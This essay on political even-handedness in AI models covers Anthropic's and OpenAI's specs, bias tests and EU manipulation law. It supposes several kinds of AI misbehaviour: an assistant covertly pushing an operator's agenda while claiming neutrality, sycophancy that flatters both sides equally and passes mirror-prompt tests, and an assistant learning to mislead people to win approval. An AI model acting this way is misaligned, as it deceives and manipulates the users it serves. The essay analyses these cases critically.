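OpenAI's new Model Spec has five core values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI added defaults to support human agency and dropped much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

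A company can have aims besides the one it states. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on political even-handedness while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". An executive order of July 2025 told US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, so even-handedness can also help a developer win federal contracts.

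A critic writing in Lawfare objects that Anthropic encourages users to think of Claude as having a personality, although it is a corporate product tuned under commercial constraints. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, quotes a related worry that loyalty to Anthropic could affect Claude's answers when users compare it with competitors. Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people, but users have no easy way to check that it complies.

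### Who can switch balance off

Askell and colleagues distinguish users from operators, the businesses and developers that build products on Claude. Operators can turn off balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example in an app for debate practice. Users can ask for the best case for most viewpoints, so Ines could get only the landlords' arguments.

By default, Anthropic wants Claude to show "professional reticence" about its opinions on hot-button issues such as abortion, so Claude may withhold its assessment even when a user asks for it. Anthropic therefore can't defend this default as merely delaying Claude's opinion until the user asks. OpenAI gave users more control, at least in its February 2025 Model Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists taking an objective point of view among the defaults that users could override.

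Few people seem to want an assistant to tell them how to vote. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found such requests in about 0.01% of US conversations, or roughly one in 600 of those that touched on politics. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. But in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), Anthropic reports that people asking about judicial races or ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding. Voters often hear little about these contests from anyone else, so what the assistant tells them, or declines to tell them, could matter more.

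Operators could use their freedom to mislead people. Suppose a landlords' association builds a rent-control guide on Claude and instructs it to give only the landlords' side. Ines may not be able to see that instruction, because Askell and colleagues let operators keep their instructions confidential, although Claude should not deny having any. They forbid Claude to create false impressions through "selective emphasis" or to deceive users in ways those users would object to. The guide would probably be acceptable if the association presented it as its own advocate, but not if the guide claimed to be neutral. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier OpenAI Spec barred developers from having an assistant pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

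Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". They suggest treating it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. This sign would probably be present if a business gave Claude hidden instructions to argue against its customers' politics, whether or not the customers noticed.

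The warning sign is less useful when a company secretly chooses a balanced default to moderate people's politics. Claude could answer every question honestly without knowing why its developer had trained it to answer that way. Outsiders could learn the aim only from the company's records or from an employee willing to talk.

Anthropic's rule on reliance leaves much to the user. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. They want Claude to act differently if the user has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in her interest. Claude would therefore normally keep supplying the landlords' case until Ines said she wanted to get better at making it herself. That respects her wishes, but she may never notice that she needs the practice.

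### What the published tests measure

Before launching a model, Anthropic tests whether it treats opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and rigour. A model would score poorly if it wrote a page when asked for an essay in favour of rent caps but only a sentence when asked for one against them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By October it was reporting 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by AI.

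The Stochastic Parrot also ran its own small test, in which AI judges from other developers rated two of these Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirror-image requests. That is too few pairs to confirm a rate of 99%, since a model that passes 34 of them could have a true rate as low as 82%.

The result can also depend on the grader. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts that a Claude model had already graded. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

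Even-handedness in this sense does not require an assistant to present multiple perspectives by default. An assistant could write an equally good one-sided essay for each side without mentioning objections in either. It could also agree warmly with every user, as long as it flattered left and right equally. A test that only compares the two replies would not detect this sycophancy, although each user would hear only their own side.

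These tests also measure only the models' replies, so a model could score 99% whether Ines ended up arguing better, worse or just as she did before. Anthropic is working with three outside organisations on a broader review, which also covers how the models behave. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a test of how people reason unaided after months with a particular default. OpenAI's trial with Bocconi University tested students in a single session, and Anthropic's comparison of newer and longer-term users relied on their conversations with Claude.

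### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a ban on manipulative AI that has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is illegal only if it meets all of the following conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
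- The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They indicate how regulators are likely to read the ban, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to assess what they hear. It thinks the ban would not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because quitting may be unpleasant but is unlikely to cause significant harm.

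The table applies the four conditions to three imaginary cases. Two of them, open balance and secret moderation, appeared earlier. In the third, a property company offers tenants a supposedly independent adviser that falsely tells them they have no right to challenge an eviction.

| Condition | Open balance | Secret moderation | False advice to tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | No, users can inspect the arguments | Possibly, if the developer lies about its aim | Yes, deception |
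| Impaired ability to decide | Unlikely, since users usually learn more | Only if the replies omit or distort something important | Yes |
| A different decision | Perhaps | Perhaps a vote, but hard to prove | Yes, tenants move out |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Hard to identify | Yes, they lose their homes |

Openly giving balanced answers would probably be legal, even if it had a lasting effect, over years, on how people argue. Secret moderation might also be legal, although most of the philosophers discussed earlier would object to it. To break the law, a covert programme would have to act more like the property company, which deceives people about an important decision and leaves them seriously worse off.

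The ban concerns decisions, not habits of argument. If Ines's assistant had gradually made her worse at judging evidence, a regulator would still have to show that this led her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, such as signing a bad lease. A randomised trial could show such an effect for a group, and the ban covers groups. But a default might shift millions of people slightly without appreciably impairing anyone's ability to decide, and the Act was not written with that kind of influence in mind.

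Sycophancy could fall under the ban more easily than balance could. The ban does not require a developer to intend harm, and the guidelines discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, including by exploiting human feedback. If an assistant learned to win approval by misleading people and persuaded someone to give up a treatment they needed, the harm would be much easier to establish than any harm from reading three views on rent control.

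### Consumer law and other rules

The AI Act borrows much of its wording from a 2005 EU law on unfair commercial practices. That law also covers practices that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only for decisions about things such as buying, paying for or keeping a product. It does not require significant harm. The law could therefore apply if an assistant misled Ines into paying for a subscription, but not if the assistant changed how she discussed politics.

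The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users. It defines a platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, such as a social network. A private conversation with an assistant does not obviously fit that definition.

Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or deploying AI systems with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. A default that affects how people weigh evidence is far outside that ban. US federal consumer law is broader and prohibits deceptive business practices in general, but a regulator would have to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices.

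If a company promised balanced answers in its published rules but secretly trained its assistant to favour one party, the promise would give regulators a specific claim to test. They would have much less to test if the company did provide balance but didn't disclose that it wanted to make people's politics more moderate.
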